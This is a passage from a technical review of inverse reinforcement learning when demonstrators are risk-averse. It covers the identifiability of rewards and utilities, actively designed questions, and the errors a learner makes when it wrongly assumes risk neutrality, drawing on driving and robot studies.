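Behaviour can also sometimes separate risk aversion from a mistaken belief. A mistaken belief makes one outcome seem more likely and its opposite less likely, whereas a risk-averse person gives extra weight to whichever outcome would hurt them. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 0.3, and one contract costs 10 if there is an accident while another costs 10 if there is not. With CVaR at level 0.4, their scores are 7.5 and 10, so the demonstrator will pay 6 to escape either one. A risk-neutral person would do that only if they gave both the accident and its absence a probability above 0.6, which is impossible. Everyday records rarely contain both sides of a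 bet. For example, people insure their houses against fire but have no reason to insure against there being no fire.

### Why one environment is not enough

Even when the learner knows the reward and the probabilities, and only the utility over total return is missing, one environment can still leave many utilities in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the differences between these utilities can matter for predicting behaviour in a new environment, imitating the demonstrator, and judging how good a given policy is by the demonstrator's standards.

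In their example about prediction, option A gives a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and option B gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The demonstrator chooses A. With $U(0)=0$, this choice fits every increasing utility for which

$$U(1)\ge U(0.25)+U(0.75).$$

Lazzati and Metelli take two such utilities. Both value a return of 0.25 at 0.01 and a return of 1 at 1.99, but the first values a return of 0.75 at 0.02 and the second values it at 0.99. They then change option B to give a return of 1 with probability 0.3 and a return of 0 otherwise. B is now worth 0.597 under both utilities, while option A is worth 0.505 under the first and 0.748 under the second. A learner that picked the wrong utility will therefore predict the wrong choice.

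These utilities are extreme, but more ordinary ones also lead to different choices. A linear utility barely fits the original choice, because both options have a mean of 0.5, and a squared utility fits it easily. If the new option B gives a return of 1 with probability 0.45, someone with the linear utility still prefers A, while someone with the squared one switches to B.

Changing the rewards instead of the probabilities can have the same effect. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, the two utilities differ only in whether a return of 1 is worth 0.9 or 0.8, and this difference reverses the predicted choice. Both utilities fit the original behaviour, although one inequality in the proof is printed backwards.

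A simpler example illustrates the problem with imitation and evaluation. Suppose a return of 0 has a utility of 0 and a return of 2 has a utility of 2. The demonstrator takes a sure return of 1 over a gamble that returns 2 with a probability of 45 per cent and otherwise 0. The learner can infer only that $U(1)$ is at least 0.9. If it picks 0.9, the options tie, and a program that maximises this utility may choose the gamble. But if the true value is 1.9, choosing the gamble loses one unit of utility. The two utilities also differ by one unit in the value they assign to the demonstrator's choice. Lazzati and Metelli prove that gaps of this size can occur in both imitation and evaluation.

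Their proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. They also prove that only one utility fits if the learner sees every optimal policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. This requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect that much evidence, but the result explains why data from other environments can help when more data from the same environment may not.

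### Utility and time preference together

An investor provides more varied evidence than most demonstrators, because the stock market constantly offers gambles of any size. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study a client who divides their wealth between a bond and a stock and also spends some of it. The client maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^T d_t\,U_1(c_t)\,dt+d_T\,U_2(X_T)\Big],$$

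where $c_t$ is spending at time $t$ and $X_T$ is wealth at the end. The weight $d_t$ expresses how much the client cares about time $t$. It need not fall steadily, since the client may care most about the years in which their children go to college. The learner knows how the market behaves and has to infer both utilities and the weights.

Cao and colleagues prove that this is possible under the following conditions:

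- The learner knows the client's complete policy, meaning how much they would invest and spend at every time, level of wealth and value of $d_t$.
- The policy changes smoothly. The client always holds some stock, never reaches the upper limit on it, and spends less than their wealth.
- On the final date the policy does not depend on $d_T$, and each level of spending corresponds to a single level of wealth.
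- The investment and spending rules fit together, in the sense that a certain difference between them is the same at every level of wealth.

The learner then recovers the weights and the utilities up to an affine transformation, which adds a constant or multiplies by a positive number. The proof works backwards from the final date. The share of wealth in the stock at each level of wealth determines the curvature of $U_2$ and hence its shape. The client spends until a little more spending is worth as much as a little more wealth, and this gives the shape of $U_1$. Changes in the policy over time determine the weights.

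A special case shows how investment reveals curvature. Suppose there is no spending and no discounting, and the utility of final wealth $x$ is $x^\theta/\theta$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If $m$ is the stock's expected return minus the bond's, and $\sigma$ is the stock's volatility, then the client invests a fixed share

$$\frac{m}{\sigma^2(1-\theta)}$$

in the stock. With $m=0.02$ and $\sigma=0.2$, a share of 75 per cent implies that $\theta$ is 1/3. However, a client who wrongly expects $m$ to be 0.025 will hold the same share if $\theta$ is 1/6. A learner that assumes correct beliefs will then think the client is less cautious than they are.

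The theorem separates utility from time preference, but not reward from risk attitude. The learner can observe spending and wealth as amounts of money, and each utility combines the client's taste for money with their attitude to risk. The theorem also requires the client's choices at levels of wealth they may never reach, whereas a real record shows their choices along only one path of wealth.

When data are limited, Cao and colleagues assume a particular form of utility and a constant discount factor, and fit both by maximum likelihood. They prove that the likelihood is concave near the true values, so a search that starts close enough can find them. The proof does not rule out other values further away that fit equally well.

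### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

Every positive result above relies on strong assumptions about how the demonstrator makes decisions. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what a learner could infer without them. Their learner has to infer both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single stream of behaviour, and it prefers explanations that are simple overall. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that degenerate explanations always remain.

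Someone who pays the sure cost instead of taking the gamble may want to avoid losses. They may instead want to lose as much as possible, but always choose the opposite of what they want. Or they may want nothing and always pick the option on the left. If the sure cost is always on the left, all three explanations fit the observed choices perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because "always picks the left option" is shorter than any account of costs and risk.

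The natural reply is that a learner should make assumptions about structure, which can rule out explanations that a preference for simplicity can't. Assuming that the demonstrator minimises a coherent risk measure rules out the possibility that they choose the opposite of what they want, and setting the largest cost to 1 and the smallest to 0 rules out the possibility that they have no preferences. Kang's anchor action and Cheng and colleagues' list of candidates are assumptions of the same kind.

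This reply is correct, but the assumptions then need support from outside the recorded behaviour, because the explanations they exclude fit that behaviour just as well. Prices can support an assumption about rewards, and experiments on how people choose can support an assumption about risk. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

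How much this matters depends on the purpose. In the accident example, the figure of 25 is enough to predict whether a person will pay to avoid a rare accident, but not to tell them whether they worry too much.

### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it recovers | What it fixes in advance | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope cuts with known costs (Majumdar and colleagues; Singh and colleagues) | A set that contains the true risk envelope | Costs, dynamics and the list of disturbances | Limits that never affect a choice; belief or caution |
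| Joint cuts (Singh and colleagues) | A set of products of cost weights and probabilities | Features and their signs; the list of disturbances | How each product divides into weight and probability |
| Likelihood with a movable envelope (Singh and colleagues) | Cost weights and limits on probabilities | Features, face directions, candidate trajectories, horizon and $\beta$ | Caution or unreliable choices; cost or caution |
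| Prospect-theoretic shortfall (Ratliff and Mazumdar) | Parameters of the value function | Rewards, the form of the function and the reference point; in the experiments also $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | The separate sizes of $k_+$ and $k_-$; loss aversion or curvature when gambles vary too little |
| Prospect theory in a game (Tian and colleagues) | Reward values and probability distortion | Curvature, the reference point and the possible levels of reasoning | Loss aversion, which the model leaves out |
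| Utility over total return (Lazzati and Metelli) | One utility that fits, or a test of a given utility | Rewards | Utilities that differ only in untested choices |
| Quantile choice (Sandholtz and colleagues) | The quantile $\tau$ | Values of points and field positions; league-wide chances of success | A range of $\tau$; caution or a weak team |
| Distributional IRL (Wu and colleagues) | A distribution of rewards | The risk measure and a prior | A variable reward or a smaller reliable one |
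| Chosen probabilities (Cheng and colleagues) | Cost function, risk measure and discount factor | A finite list that includes the truth; the demonstrator's trust in the stated probabilities | Candidates that the experiments so far have not separated |
| Investment and spending (Cao and colleagues) | Utilities and time preference | The market's behaviour, correct beliefs and the complete policy | Taste for money or attitude to risk |

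## Which demonstrations would separate reward from risk attitude?

Many of the situations a learner passively observes give it no new information. If it can choose the situations, it can look for ones where the combinations of reward and risk attitude that still fit the demonstrations predict different choices.

Chen and colleagues use this idea to learn a risk envelope faster. They point out that a robot working near people causes many of the events those people respond to. For example, a robot driving the lead car decides when that car brakes, so it can create situations in which the follower's next action will be informative.

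Their method builds on the cuts described earlier, whose direction depends only on the costs at the observed action. The learner can therefore estimate the direction of a cut in advance. After each demonstration it takes three steps:

1. For each possible event, it simulates many random actions that the person might take next and computes the direction of the cut that each would produce.
2. It scores the event by how much these directions differ from those of earlier cuts that shrank the envelope.
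3. It draws the next event at random, with higher-scoring events exponentially more likely.

In one simulated run, the learner assigned three events probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17 at the seventh step and drew the most likely one. The next demonstration removed a region that the passive method still had not explored at step 47 of another run. Across six simulated systems, predictions improved faster and varied less between runs when the learner chose the events. Chen and colleagues plot the prediction error but do not state how many times faster the learning was.

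They also tested people in a driving simulator, but did not compare active and passive learning there because participants tended to change their driving style between runs to "do better". Instead, they looked at one continuous session and checked whether the method would have given higher probability to the events that turned out to be informative. The most informative moment came when a participant kept driving fast while closing in on the leading car. At that point, the method would have given acceleration by the leading car a probability of 0.42, compared with the 0.4 used in the experiment, which is weak support for the method.

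Active sampling may also change the envelope while the learner is measuring it, because if the learner makes the leading car brake more often, the follower may come to expect braking. The method does not separate reward from risk attitude, since it needs the costs before it can make any cuts.

### A question that separates two explanations

Cheng and colleagues try to learn the costs and the risk measure together by asking questions. Suppose a customer sends parcels that can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. On time costs 0 and a loss costs 1. The learner is considering two explanations of the customer's choices:

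- The customer is risk-neutral, and a late parcel costs 0.2.
- The customer is cautious and uses CVaR at level 0.4, and a late parcel costs 0.5.

If one delivery service is always late and another loses parcels with probability $q$, both explanations predict the same choice for every $q$. The risk-neutral customer compares 0.2 with $q$, and the cautious customer compares 0.5 with $q/0.4$, so both prefer the late service when $q$ exceeds 0.2.

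The learner should instead offer a slow service, which is late with probability 0.4 and never loses a parcel, and a careless service, which loses parcels with probability 0.14 and is never late:

| | Slow service | Careless service | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral customer | 0.08 | 0.14 | Slow |
| Cautious customer | 0.50 | 0.35 | Careless |

This works because neither bad event has a probability above 0.4. CVaR then multiplies both risks by the same factor, 2.5, which cancels when the customer compares them, so the choice depends only on how bad lateness is relative to loss.

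Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two candidates on the learner's list, there is a question that would distinguish them. The proof does not cover someone who considers only the worst possible outcome.

They then prove that even random questions will eventually identify the true candidate, as long as it is on the list. Small changes in the probabilities barely change how the options compare, so every question that separates the candidates has many similar questions that also separate them, and random selection keeps producing such questions.

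When decisions continue indefinitely, the learner chooses the transition probabilities of a whole MDP, and the demonstrator gives an action for every state. A choice between a moderate cost soon and a larger cost later, both certain, can help identify the discount factor, because the risk measure does not affect a choice between certain outcomes.

### One round of questioning

The learner's main tool is regret. A candidate's regret is the extra risk, by that candidate's own standard, of the option the demonstrator chose compared with the best option. The true candidate always has a regret of zero if the demonstrator makes no mistakes. One round has three steps:

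1. **Design the question.** The learner takes the two candidates with the highest weights and looks for probabilities that would lead them to choose differently, with a large regret for each if it had to accept the other's choice. It maximises the product of these two regrets. In the parcel example the regrets are 0.06 for the risk-neutral customer and 0.15 for the cautious one, which is the best product that any question of this form can achieve.
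2. **Observe the choice.** Suppose the customer picks the careless service.
3. **Reweight the candidates.** The learner adds each candidate's regret in this round to its earlier regrets and sets the weights by

$$w_i\propto\exp\Big(-k\sum_{n}\Phi_n(i)\Big),$$

where $\Phi_n(i)$ is the regret of candidate $i$ in round $n$ and $k$ controls how fast the learner reacts.

With equal starting weights and $k=4$, the value used in the main simulations, one such answer raises the cautious candidate's weight from 0.50 to only 0.56. The learner would need 20 such answers to reach 0.99. Yet under the model's assumptions, one answer is enough to rule out the risk-neutral candidate, since a risk-neutral customer would never choose the careless service. The weights therefore do not measure how strong the evidence is.

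Reacting slowly is meant to allow for people's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues expect their rule to tolerate some mistakes but do not test this. Raising $k$ to 10 reduces the 20 answers to 8, but they warn that a learner with too high a $k$ may settle on the wrong candidate.

### Designed and random questions in simulation

Cheng and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who minimises a mixture of mean cost and CVaR. The simulation had three outcomes, two options per question and 36 candidates. In each run, the learner could choose from 500 sets of probabilities. It took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true candidate with random questions, and was much faster with designed ones. It was slower when it also had to find the discount factor.

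The simulations do not test the ambiguity in the parcel example. All the candidate cost functions use the same three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, and differ only in which outcome gets which value. The learner has to find out which outcome is worst, but does not have to find out whether the middle outcome costs 0.2 or 0.5. Two choices between guaranteed outcomes would have been enough to identify the cost function. The theorem covers the harder case, but the simulations do not show how many questions the learner would need for it.

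Cheng and colleagues intend their method for automated investment advice, and they accept that a client will not answer hundreds of questions. They prove that a single question can separate any number of risk measures if the costs are known, but for 36 candidate measures that question would have 36 options and 73 possible outcomes.

### When the truth is not on the list

In another simulation, the learner knew the costs and considered 21 CVaR levels, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. The true level, 0.24, was not among them. The learner eventually converged on one level with designed questions but never did with random ones. Cheng and colleagues call that level the closest candidate and count the result in favour of designed questions. However, 0.22 and 0.26 are equally close to the true level, so a learner that puts almost all its weight on one of them is overconfident.

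An error of 0.02 in the level would rarely matter, but a missing cost function could do more harm. Suppose the customer is the cautious one, but every candidate on the list has a lateness cost of 0.2. If the learner only compares certain lateness with a chance of loss, the risk-neutral candidate will fit every answer with zero regret, and the learner will infer that the customer is risk-neutral.

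The choice between the slow and the careless service would expose the error, because every candidate on the list would then have positive regret. But the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1, so the weights don't show that no candidate fits. It would be sensible to check the lowest total regret as well.

Some methods avoid the list by keeping every function that fits the answers. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses questions that offer a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, and turns each answer into an inequality that the utility must satisfy. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) use adaptive questions to narrow down a prospect-theoretic value function and the probability weighting together, then evaluate a financial risk by the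 worst combination still possible. Keeping every function that fits avoids an arbitrary choice between explanations, but the evaluation may be very cautious until the customer has answered enough questions.

### How many environments would fix a utility?

Lazzati and Metelli use the standard gamble to prove that optimal behaviour in every possible environment determines the demonstrator's utility. In a standard gamble, the demonstrator chooses between a sure return and a gamble on a better or a worse one. The learner varies the probability of the better return until the demonstrator is indifferent. Given the utilities of the better and worse returns, the learner can then calculate the utility of the sure one.

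The learner starts with only two known values, $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The obvious gamble would be between returns of 0 and $H$. But in the proof's environments both outcomes of the gamble follow the same first action and share its reward. Since no reward exceeds 1, the two returns can differ by at most $H-1$. The proof therefore links three gambles:

- a sure 1.5 against a gamble between $H$ and 1
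- a sure 1 against a gamble between 1.5 and 0.5
- a sure 0.5 against a gamble between 1 and 0

In a two-step task, a demonstrator with the utility $\sqrt{2G}$ for a return of $G$ is indifferent in three gambles when the probability of the better return is about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.71. These probabilities give three equations in three unknowns, with the solution $U(0.5)=1$, $U(1)=1.41$ and $U(1.5)=1.73$. The learner can then find the utility of any other return with one more gamble.

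Nobody could complete this procedure because there are infinitely many returns, but an approximation takes fewer questions. In a five-step task, estimating the utility at every tenth of a unit requires finding 49 points of indifference. A learner can locate each to within one percentage point in seven choices by repeatedly halving the range of probabilities. The total is 343 choices if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, about ten times the 33 questions that Lazzati and Metelli's participants answered.

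The proof also assumes that the learner knows the rewards, since otherwise it could not offer a sure return of 1.5. A learner that does not know the rewards could start with choices without randomness, because those depend only on the rewards. In the parcel example, the risk-neutral customer would accept three late parcels to avoid losing one, because $3\times0.2$ is less than 1, but the cautious customer would not, because $3\times0.5$ is more than 1. The learner could use such choices to find the rewards and then use gambles to find the risk attitude. This assumes that rewards add up, so the learner would be wrong about a customer who minds the third late parcel more than the first.

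### Choosing environments for a risk-neutral demonstrator

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how to choose environments efficiently when demonstrators are risk-neutral. The learner has a fixed set of environments that share one unknown reward but have different transition probabilities. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

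The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the best policy in each environment would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. A large change means that demonstrations there reveal a lot about that part. The learner asks for the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts it is still unsure of.

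Villin and colleagues measure success by how much a program loses when it acts on the inferred reward instead of the true one. They prove that, after the initial phase, the largest such loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, more demonstrations may not remove a further loss, because part of the reward may never have affected behaviour in the available environments.

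In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were walled off, where the demonstrator moves at random and so reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good. The proof does not cover this version, and the version it does cover caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing between environments made no difference when they were all equivalent.

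The guarantee does not generally carry over to risk-averse demonstrators. Villin and colleagues allow for some misspecification, but only if a single reward close to the true one explains the behaviour in every environment. This covers a demonstrator who is somewhat more random than the learner assumes, but risk aversion can violate the condition. The cautious demonstrator in the previous section, for whom an accident costs 10, acts like a risk-neutral person with an accident cost of 25 as long as the probability of an accident is at most 0.4. At a probability of 0.6 the equivalent cost is 16.7, and at 0.8 it is 12.5. A learner that chooses varied environments will find that no single cost fits them all and can only compromise. If the probability is at most 0.4 in every environment, a cost of 25 fits everywhere, and the learner will predict well there without finding the true cost.

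The rule for choosing environments might still be useful. A learner could calculate how choices respond to changes in the reward and in the risk measure, then pick environments where the two responses differ. This extension would need a new proof, because the existing one relies on the expected return being linear in the unknown reward weights. With an unknown risk measure, those weights multiply unknown probability weights, so the objective is no longer linear in all the unknowns together.

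### Do the answers describe everyday behaviour?

Designed questions state the probabilities. If people accept the stated numbers, mistaken beliefs can't explain their answers. In everyday life people have to judge the probabilities themselves, so a learner that applies a risk attitude from a questionnaire to everyday behaviour still has to make assumptions about beliefs.

People may also respond differently when they act than when they answer questions. Even when people only answer questions, Lazzati and Metelli's small study suggested that their risk attitude may not carry over from single gambles to a series of decisions. The problem is probably smaller for an investment adviser, whose questions and advice both concern amounts of money, than for a driving program. A driving program also cannot set the probabilities freely, because real cars obey the laws of physics. Cheng and colleagues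 leave learning with limited control over the probabilities to future work.

Combining evidence from several environments works only if the person has the same risk attitude in all of them. The football coaches' estimated quantiles changed with field position and the state of the game, which could reflect a changing risk attitude or something else. Attitudes may also depend on who bears the consequences, for example when a driver has passengers. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes an experiment that compares people's risk aversion when the money is for themselves and when it is for someone else.

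A change in risk attitude can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose lateness always costs the parcel customer 0.5, but they use CVaR at level 0.4 when they answer a questionnaire and at level 0.8 when they send real parcels. With real parcels, they prefer certain lateness to a chance of loss once that chance exceeds 0.4. A learner that applies the questionnaire level to these choices will calculate a lateness cost of $0.4/0.4=1$, which implies that the customer minds a late parcel as much as a lost one. Choices between slow and careless services would avoid this error. As long as neither bad event has a probability above 0.4, the CVaR level cancels in both settings, and the choices imply a lateness cost of 0.5 in each.

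## How badly do risk-neutral models misread risk-averse demonstrators?

Assuming risk neutrality avoids the work of designing demonstrations that separate reward from risk attitude, but how much the resulting error matters depends on what the learner is for. In the accident example, an inflated accident penalty of 25 predicted the cautious demonstrator's choices well enough as long as accidents were rare. The true penalty was 10, so a program that uses 25 will choose badly on the demonstrator's behalf in a task where accidents are almost certain.

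Predicting a demonstrator's behavior in the same task, recovering the reward, and acting in a new task each require separate evidence. Experiments with people mostly measure prediction, because researchers cannot observe a person's true reward. The evidence on recovered rewards comes from simulations and theorems.

### Predicting ten drivers

Singh and colleagues tested their likelihood method on ten people who followed a lead car in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to supply training data. The researchers then divided a final drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and used these as test data.

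The risk-sensitive model estimated a risk envelope and cost weights. The risk-neutral model estimated only the weights and ranked actions by their expected cost under the leader's true probabilities, but was otherwise the same. For each test segment, Singh and colleagues measured the gap between the car's predicted and actual paths. The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced this error. The averages over the ten drivers are calculated from their individual results.

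| Prediction error | Worst driver | Best driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | 2.6 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Relative speed | −0.3 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| Sideways distance | −2.7 | 22.2 | 11.0 |
| Sideways speed | −3.0 | 22.9 | 9.8 |

Errors in following distance fell for all ten drivers, but both sideways errors rose for participant 3. Singh and colleagues report that the clearest gains were for participants 2, 5, 6 and 9, whom they describe as more averse to risk or ambiguity. That description rests partly on the fitted model, so it is not independent evidence, but some of the driving supports it. Participant 2 stayed about six car-lengths behind the leader on average. Participant 4, whose envelope looked risk-neutral and for whom the two models did about equally well, stayed about three behind.

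The largest gains were for participant 2, whose inferred envelope gave braking a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, against a true value of 0.3. In one test segment, the cars were less than four car-lengths apart and the driver braked. The risk-sensitive model gave this a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and gave more weight to paths that would have closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model was clearly better in four other segments, where the cars were five or six car-lengths apart and a wrong prediction was less dangerous. In two of those, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about one manoeuvre too early. Singh and colleagues blame overfitting and a shortage of training data.

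Participant 5, who repeatedly braked in advance to keep a safe distance, is harder to explain. The fitted envelope gives braking by the leader a very low probability and acceleration a wide range of probabilities. Singh and colleagues attribute the driver's braking to uncertainty about the leader's acceleration. But a driver who hardly expects the leader to brake has little reason to drop back, so the envelope may be compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

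The cost weights of these two drivers also differ in an unexpected way:

| Weight on | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Falling behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

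The accident example suggests that a risk-neutral learner would make up for the missing caution by raising the weight on getting too close. It did so for participant 5, by a factor of two and a half, but it halved that weight for participant 2, the driver whose envelope exaggerated the chance of braking. Singh and colleagues point out that participant 2's other weights are very similar in the two models, so the risk-sensitive model's better predictions must come mainly from the envelope. They conclude that adjusting the costs is not enough to mimic such a driver. This is a fair conclusion about prediction with these six features, but the experiment cannot show which learner came closer to the drivers' true weights, because those are unknown.

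### Is it risk attitude that improves the predictions?

The risk-sensitive model contains the risk-neutral one as a special case, because its envelope can shrink to the single point of the true probabilities. It should fit the training data at least as well, if the search for the best parameters works. It can still do worse on new data, because its extra parameters may have fitted noise, so the test drive is a fair comparison. If the two models were equally good, all ten errors in following distance would fall only about once in a thousand times. The drivers all faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so their results are not fully independent, but the improvement is probably real.

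The cause of the improvement is less certain. Singh and colleagues say that the risk in the game comes mainly from the leader's speeding up and slowing down, not from its sideways movement. Yet the sideways errors fell by about as much on average as the forward ones. This may be because each candidate trajectory combines steering with pedal inputs, so a model that picks the right braking may also pick the right steering. It may also be that a more flexible model predicts better even if the added flexibility doesn't represent risk preferences.

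The risk-neutral model was also at a disadvantage because it used probabilities that Singh and colleagues never told the participants. A risk-neutral driver who believed that the leader brakes 60 per cent of the time would look much like participant 2. Participant 2's envelope has a lower limit of 0.5, so it excludes the true probability of 0.3. CVaR with correct beliefs cannot produce this result, because a CVaR envelope always includes the true distribution. Unless the data determine the lower limit poorly, at least part of this driver's apparent caution came from a mistaken belief.

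A risk-neutral learner that estimated the drivers' beliefs would have been a useful third model to compare. It would need only three extra parameters, one fewer than the number of manoeuvres. If it had predicted as well as the risk-sensitive model, the drivers' attitude to risk would have explained little of the gains.

### Yellow lights and cup towers

Stating the probabilities removes some of this doubt. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would bring a late-return fine. The light had either a 95 or a 5 per cent chance of turning red. Some questions stated the probability, some described what had happened to earlier drivers, and some gave no information. Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating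 had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent.

A Boltzmann model with known rewards cannot produce such a majority, so Kwon and colleagues compared it with a version that uses cumulative prospect theory. The two fitted about equally well at 95 per cent, but the prospect-theory version fitted much better at 5 per cent.

The same pattern appeared in a game in which a person and a robot arm stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower.

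The comparison of fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwon and colleagues measured how well each model matched the same choices used to fit it. With two options, each model has only one proportion to match, and the prospect-theoretic model has six adjustable parameters. They also seem to have run their significance tests on 30 random draws of those parameters instead of on people, since the test for the 50 online cup-stackers has 29 degrees of freedom. The answers do show that most people chose the option with the lower expected reward.

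A further experiment measured how the wrong prediction affects people's work with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, ten people built towers with it, and they built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable tower, so the robot often reached for a cup that the person wanted and had to change its plan. With the prospect-theoretic model, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. The sample was small and six of the ten people had worked with the robot before, but both differences were statistically significant.

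A person who chose the stable tower gave up only one point in expected value, yet the robot predicted the wrong tower. When Kwon and colleagues made the expected rewards at the traffic light very different, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time. A risk-neutral model that knows the rewards therefore seems most likely to fail when the options have similar expected rewards.

An IRL learner would not be given the rewards. It could infer that the stable tower was worth a little more than 21 points, instead of 20, and so predict that people would choose it. The robots would then have stopped clashing with people, but the inferred reward would have been wrong.

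### Recovering the reward in simulation

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators whose true rewards they could set. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate rewards. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of every candidate. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely has a log loss of 4.16.

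Two of their biases resemble attitudes to risk. A pessimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value and $\omega$ is negative, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Given a choice between a sure loss of 4 and a 0.2 chance of losing 10, a pessimist with $\omega=-0.1$ treats the chance as 0.40 and slightly prefers the sure loss. This is similar to a risk envelope, since the outcomes keep their values and the bad ones count as more likely.

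The other is called prospect bias. It replaces each reward $r$ by

$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\log(1+r) & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ -c\log(1+|r|) & \text{if } r<0,\end{cases}$$

where $c$ sets the degree of loss aversion. This bends each reward separately and not the total return, so it mixes risk attitude with something else. Someone with this bias values three rewards of 1 at $3\log 2=2.08$ and a single reward of 3 at $\log 4=1.39$. They prefer the three small rewards even when both options are certain and have the same total. A utility over the total return would make them indifferent.

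Chan and colleagues note that a demonstrator with prospect bias solves an ordinary MDP whose reward is $f(r)$. A risk-neutral learner that can choose any reward could therefore infer $f(r)$ and predict this demonstrator correctly in every environment. Its only error would be inferring $f(r)$ instead of $r$, the reward the experimenters specified. This form of prospect bias is thus a poor test of what happens when a learner ignores a real attitude to risk, and pessimism is a better one.

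Chan and colleagues then gave the learner a wrong model, which assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta=10$ whatever the true bias. Inference became so much worse that a learner could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. They report the losses for the separate biases only in a plot, so the text gives no number for pessimists alone.

Data can be worse than no data. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to an accident costing 10 or 25. The true cost is 10, and the demonstrator uses CVaR at level 0.4 and makes Boltzmann mistakes with $\beta=1$. When the accident probability is 0.2, the demonstrator scores the gamble as a cost of 5, so they pay a sure cost of 4 to avoid it about 73 per cent of the time. Suppose they pay in seven of ten choices.

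Under a risk-neutral model, someone with an accident cost of 10 would pay only 12 per cent of the time, and someone with a cost of 25 would pay 73 per cent of the time. After ten choices, a learner using this model gives the true cost of 10 a probability of about 0.0001. Its log loss on the true cost has risen from 0.69 to about 9, and more data will raise it further. A learner with the right risk measure gives the true cost a probability close to 1, because a cautious person with an accident cost of 25 would almost never gamble, yet both learners predict the next choice equally well.

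However, log loss depends only on the probability a learner gives the true reward, so it can penalise a learner that narrowly misses that reward as much as one that settles on the opposite reward. It also does not measure how badly a program would act on the inferred reward. The environments were also small and mostly random. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model was also very harmful in a simulated driving task, but the bias there was short-sighted planning rather than risk aversion.

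Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better in many cases than one using the Boltzmann model. So a model that gets the demonstrator's caution only roughly right may be enough, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' experiments with different CVaR levels. A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. On a grid with a hole, for example, a rational demonstrator may always take the detour, whereas an optimist goes straight for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is. Every bias that Chan and colleagues tested except prospect bias had some strength at which the demonstrator was more informative than a rational one.

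### Which wrong models do no harm?

Simulations cover only the cases tested. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove which wrong models still lead to an acceptable reward when the data are unlimited. Their weaker standard for an acceptable reward is that it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

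A Boltzmann learner meets the weaker standard if the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and its most likely actions are always those with the highest expected return. It meets the stronger standard only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, possibly with a different $\beta$. If a learner assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any departure from that model can lead it to a reward that is unacceptable by either standard.

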